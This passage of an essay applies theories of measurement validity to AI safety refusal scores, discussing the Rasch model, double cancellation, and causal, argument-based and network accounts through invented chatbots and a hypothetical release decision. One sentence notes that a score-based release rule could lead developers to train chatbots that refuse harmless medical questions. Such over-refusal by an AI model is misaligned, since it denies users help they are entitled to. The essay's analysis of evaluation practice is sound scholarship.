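Brent Mundy and Chris Swoyer answer this objection by applying the axioms to properties, such as being five metres long, instead of to observable objects. Observations then serve as evidence for the axioms. Chang's history is also compatible with part of the original theory, because it begins with an ordering that people could feel. People needed that initial ordering before they could develop instruments to correct it.

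For safety scores, this suggests treating reviewers' comparisons as a starting point that later evidence can overturn. Reviewers might rank a chatbot highly for safety because it apologises before giving harmful instructions. An evaluator could correct that ranking by checking whether the instructions work. But the correction has to rest on evidence other than the score under test, or the scores would again be guaranteed to match the comparisons.

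### Scales and the work of measuring

Critics also complain that the theory describes the mathematics of scales but leaves out how people measure. Tal (2013) surveys a newer philosophy of measurement that focuses on practice and on models of the measuring process. These philosophers distinguish an instrument's *indication*, such as the digits on a display, from the *outcome*, a claim about the object that includes corrections and uncertainty. For example, a careful length measurement corrects for the ruler's expansion in warm weather.

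On this account, Heron's 92% is an indication, and the outcome would be the refusal rate corrected for the judge's errors, together with its uncertainty. The evaluator should also show that different judges and tests lead to consistent outcomes.

Rizza (2025) replies that recent critics, including Tal, have cut measurement theory off from the scientific work that gave it a purpose. Vessonen argues in *Psychometrics versus Representational Theory of Measurement* that the two approaches deal with different aspects of measurement, so researchers can accept both. Vessonen's *Representation in measurement* (2021) keeps the theory as a formal foundation while trying to avoid its main problems. This approach seems right for safety scores. The representation condition defines what it means for scores to rank chatbots correctly, but an evaluator needs other methods to deal with a lenient judge.

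### The dispute over the Rasch model

Additive conjoint measurement gave psychologists a way to test whether an attribute has equal steps, but few used it. In the title of a 1992 article, the psychologist Norman Cliff called abstract measurement theory a "revolution that never happened". The statistician Cosma Shalizi finds the neglect conspicuous because this work let scientists investigate part of the question of validity. Others doubt the method itself. Guenter Trendler's *Conjoint measurement undone*, discussed in *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology* (2019), disputes that ordering is enough to establish measurement.

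In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Michell (1997) separates the scientific task of showing that an attribute is quantitative from the instrumental task of building a procedure to estimate it. Michell argues that psychologists went straight to the second task. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, Michell (2000) calls this pathological because researchers accepted a hypothesis without testing it and then ignored the omission.

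Borsboom and Mellenbergh accept the criticism of researchers who simply add up item scores, but not of those who use item response theory. In the Rasch version, the logarithm of the odds of passing is a difference between two numbers:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = θ − b

In the Rasch model, the test-taker's ability (θ) and the item's difficulty (b) contribute to the result without interacting, so several writers regard the model as conjoint measurement with probabilities in place of exact results. Researchers also test such models against data and often reject them. These tests check all of a model's assumptions together, but Borsboom and Mellenbergh point out that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation.

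Benjamin Wright, in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, describes Rasch measurement as a way to deliberately construct an interval scale from qualitative observations. Cliff thought the evidence for interval status was not compelling because the data contain so much error. *Is Error Fatal to Interval Measurement?* quotes this objection and defends the Rasch model.

Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, replies that the model gets its equal steps from error. To see why, add a number s for the amount of noise:

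P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)/s))

Suppose Heron's θ is 3, Egret's is 1 and a request has a difficulty of 2. With s = 1, Heron refuses 73% of the time and Egret 27%. If Heron's θ were 30, it would refuse almost every time, so a θ of 3 can be distinguished from a θ of 30 in the data. As s approaches zero, Heron's refusal rate approaches 100% and Egret's approaches 0%, whether Heron's θ is 3 or 30, so only their order can be recovered. In other sciences, better observation makes measurements more precise, but here it would remove the equal steps. Michell compares this to an astronomer seeing planets only through haze, which were probably never there if they vanish when the haze clears.

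The comparison works better for noise from the judge than for a chatbot's own randomness. If a chatbot chooses its words partly at random, its chance of refusing a request is a real feature of the chatbot, and removing the randomness would produce a different chatbot.

Michell also describes a test that gets closer to equal steps. The informative comparisons set a better test-taker on a harder item against a worse test-taker on an easier one, because order alone can't settle them. Consider these invented refusal rates:

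| | Plain requests | Requests in a story | Encoded requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| Egret | 88% | 78% | 70% |
| Stork | 80% | 65% | 50% |

The chatbots have the same order in every column, and the kinds of request have the same order in every row. Heron refuses story requests more often than Egret refuses plain ones (90% against 88%), so in an additive model

θ(Heron) − b(story) > θ(Egret) − b(plain)

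Egret refuses encoded requests more often than Stork refuses story requests (70% against 65%), so

θ(Egret) − b(encoded) > θ(Stork) − b(story)

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling what appears on both sides gives

θ(Heron) − b(encoded) > θ(Stork) − b(plain)

Heron should therefore refuse encoded requests more often than Stork refuses plain ones. But Heron refuses 75% of encoded requests and Stork refuses 80% of plain ones, so no additive scale fits the table, even though every simple ranking is consistent. The condition the table violates is called double cancellation. Testing it takes a lot of data, because the evaluator would need nearly 2,000 requests of each kind to distinguish the two-point gap between 90% and 88% from chance.

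Borsboom and Mellenbergh would not conclude that the attribute is not quantitative. A single quantitative tendency could produce these rates if the chance of refusing rose with it along a curve whose shape differed between encoded requests and other requests. They consider double cancellation a useful check where an additive model is plausible, but not part of the definition of measurement.

Michell's criticism applies more strongly to how people build tests. Psychometricians often discard items that fit badly, and with enough effort they can find items to fit almost any model, so a good fit obtained this way is weak evidence about the attribute. Michell wants a theory that explains what makes one item require twice as much ability as another, and nobody has such a theory for refusing harmful requests.

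If a Rasch model fits, a chatbot one unit above another on its scale has about 2.7 times the odds of refusing any given request, and an evaluator can check this on new requests. A successful check would justify using the scale for prediction, but it would not show that a unit is a fixed amount of safety.

### The causal account

Borsboom's criterion requires that the attribute exist and cause the differences in scores, instead of requiring a representation theorem. To defend Heron's score this way, a developer would have to find whatever in the model produces refusals and show that changing it changes the score. A high score that came from a lenient judge would fail the criterion, even if the scores ranked the chatbots well.

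Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, finds this causal account too demanding for language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning or morality as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in certain ways. Researchers who study models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or facts about a particular place. A defender of the account could conclude that nobody should speak of measuring capabilities in these models, but Freiesleben thinks that would give up useful language. A defender could instead equate a capability with the behaviour itself, but then there would be no separate cause, since one kind of behaviour doesn't generally cause another.

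Freiesleben's examples are broad capabilities. Refusing harmful requests is a narrower behaviour, so researchers may be more likely to find its cause. Even then, a developer would need to show that the same cause operates when users disguise their requests.

### The argument-based account

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane held that people validate interpretations and uses of a score, not the score itself. Someone who wants to use Heron's 92% to approve a release would have to state each step from the judge's verdicts to the decision and give evidence for each one. The steps might run from the verdicts to a refusal rate, from that rate to behaviour with real users, and from that behaviour to the conclusion that the amount of harm is acceptable. Messick also counted the ethical consequences of using the score as part of validation. A release rule based on the score might, for example, encourage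 developers to train chatbots that refuse harmless medical questions.

Critics such as Borsboom object that this makes validity so broad that it is hard to say where anyone establishes it. Freiesleben adds that the account does little to help work out what the score measures.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, develop a similar approach for AI. They distinguish a *criterion*, which people can observe directly, from a *construct*, which people can't. "Heron will refuse new requests of this kind" is a claim about a criterion, and mainly requires representative requests and realistic conditions. "Heron will rarely give users harmful answers" concerns a different criterion, so it also requires evidence that the score predicts that criterion. "Heron is safe" is a claim about a construct and requires the most evidence. Following Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen,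 they allow that a score can be valid for predicting something useful even if nobody agrees on what the score measures.

When evaluation results inform a decision, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on how much risk is acceptable and asking for stronger evidence where errors could do more harm. The same result might justify using a model in a puzzle game but not in medical triage.

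### The network account

In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of laws connecting it to other concepts and to observations. For Heron, the developer would write down the expected relations before testing. For example, scores should correlate positively with scores on other refusal tests that use different methods, and only weakly with arithmetic skill. If the data match these predictions, the developer has some reason to call the score a measure of refusal.

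Freiesleben prefers this account because it gives content to a concept without requiring an inner cause. The account is also easier to test with models than with people, since the same model can take many tests. When the results conflict with the network, either the benchmark or the theory could be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature.

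On this account, the weak agreement that Desai and colleagues found among refusal benchmarks would count against many current scores. But a developer could remove a conflict by revising the network, just as a software analyst could rewrite the description of complexity to suit a metric. Borsboom also objects that correlations of any size are not enough to show what a test measures. Salaudeen and colleagues also want such networks but note that AI evaluation still lacks explicit ones.

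### Tests made for people

Freiesleben suggests starting with a network borrowed from human psychology, because people will interpret words such as "reasoning" in their human sense anyway. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, warn against borrowing the tests. A test designed for humans may not measure the same thing in an AI, just as a heart-rate monitor showing zero on a robot arm would not mean that the robot was dead.

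Such a result can easily mislead, for example on a personality questionnaire. Suppose a model answers 4 to every question on a scale from 1 to 5, and half the questions are worded in reverse. The examiner scores its answers to the reversed questions as 2, so its average is 3. In one reference sample, human averages ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 across five traits, so the model would look human without having any personality.

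Sühr and colleagues therefore ask for *measurement invariance*. If X is a test result, ξ the attribute and g the group a test-taker belongs to, then

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Test-takers with the same amount of the attribute being measured should have the same distribution of results, whichever group they come from. This condition also applies to refusal tests, although they don't usually come from human psychology. Stewart and colleagues looked for violations by comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models item by item on HarmBench.

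Sühr and colleagues also discuss the view, which they attribute to Moritz Hardt, that benchmarks only need to rank models. When researchers recreated the test sets of two image benchmarks, the models' rankings stayed largely the same but their accuracies changed. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are valuable for ranking models, but add that the rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. A rule that approves any chatbot scoring above 90% relies on the score itself, which can change even when the rankings don't.

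### Scores as stipulated indexes

The statistician David Hand uses the term *pragmatic measurement* for cases where the procedure also defines what it measures. To produce a consumer price index, for example, statisticians choose a basket of goods, weight them and track the total cost. They have to choose a basket that suits the index's purpose and explain any changes to the basket, but they needn't show that a "price level" exists apart from the index.

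According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stevens similarly thought researchers should adopt scales for their usefulness in describing data. A developer could likewise define Heron's refusal index as the percentage of a published set of requests that Heron refuses. The developer would have to keep the set and the judge stable, and show that people make better decisions with the index than without it.

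An index of this kind defines the quantity it measures, so it can't misrepresent that quantity. But two developers with different request sets would be measuring different quantities, even if both called them "refusal". Michell accepts that usefulness matters in science but denies that it is ever enough to make an empirical claim true. The usefulness of an index would therefore not entitle the developer to say that Heron has a stronger tendency to refuse than Egret.

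The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that some concepts, such as poverty, have too many aspects to represent with one number, and that researchers should instead use a table of indexes, or different measures for different purposes. Safety may well be such a concept, particularly where chatbots rank differently on different harms.

### Perrier's programme for a formal theory

Perrier proposes combining several of these approaches. The programme is based on the representational theory, the mathematical theory of measure that underlies probability, and a combination of metrology (the science of physical measurement) with psychometrics. Different methods would apply at different levels of an AI system, so engineers would measure a chip's power use with physical instruments and evaluators would infer alignment from patterns of behaviour. Perrier accepts that purely axiomatic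 methods are often too rigid for complex AI systems.

The programme assumes that stable hidden attributes exist, then treats consistent and predictive results as evidence for them. Perrier calls this methodological realism. This position is easier to satisfy than Borsboom's account because the evidence can come from a model's behaviour, even if no one has found a mechanism.

Perrier also proposes defining an AI observable as a measurable function from the possible states of a system to the real numbers. This would exclude concepts that nobody can turn into a procedure, but little else. Counting how often a chatbot writes "hibiscus" also gives a measurable function, so the definition can't replace internal validation. The proposal is an outline in which Perrier has not yet shown that the combined theory changes the verdict on any real benchmark.

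### One refusal score and a release decision

Suppose Heron's developer will release a new version only if it refuses at least 90% of a fixed set of harmful requests, and the version scores 92%. The developer has this evidence:

- Reviewers who hadn't seen the scores ranked the new version and five earlier ones in the same order as the scores.
- Nobody knows what inside the model produces its refusals.
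- The scores agree poorly with two other refusal tests.
- Of the five earlier versions, the two that scored above 90% gave fewer than 10 harmful answers per 100,000 queries in use, and the three below 90% gave more.

| Account | "This version has a stronger tendency to refuse than the earlier ones" | Approving the release |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Supported, for these versions and requests like these | Not settled by the order alone |
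| Causal | Not established without evidence of what produces the refusals | Not settled |
| Argument-based | Plausible, but the decision may not depend on it | Defensible for a similar product and users, if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Network | Doubtful until someone explains the disagreement with other tests | Some support from the record of harmful answers |
| Pragmatic | True only in the sense that the index is higher | Reasonable while the rule keeps working |

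The record of harmful answers is encouraging but limited. If the scores were unrelated to behaviour in use and the versions were independent, the two highest-scoring versions would still be the two best about one time in ten. A defender of the argument-based account would probably want more evidence before approving a product that could do serious harm.

The representational theorist's main difficulty is with the 90% threshold. If the scores are only ordinal, that figure has no meaning outside the test. But the developer could base the threshold on an earlier version of the model whose behaviour in use was acceptable, and require the new version to refuse at least as consistently. This rule uses only the order of the versions, so the reviewers' comparisons would support it even if the developer replaced the test requests and every percentage changed.

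If the new version can also send emails and run programs, the argument-based and pragmatic grounds for release become much weaker, because the record comes from versions that could only write text. A developer who knew what caused the refusals could check whether that cause still operates when the model uses tools, but one with only an index would have to collect a new record, possibly by releasing the product first.

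The verdicts can also differ in the other direction. Suppose researchers find the cause of Heron's refusals and reviewers confirm the order of the scores, but Heron gives more harmful answers in use because more people now ask for dangerous help. The score would still measure the tendency to refuse on the causal and representational accounts, but it would no longer justify the release on the argument-based and pragmatic accounts.
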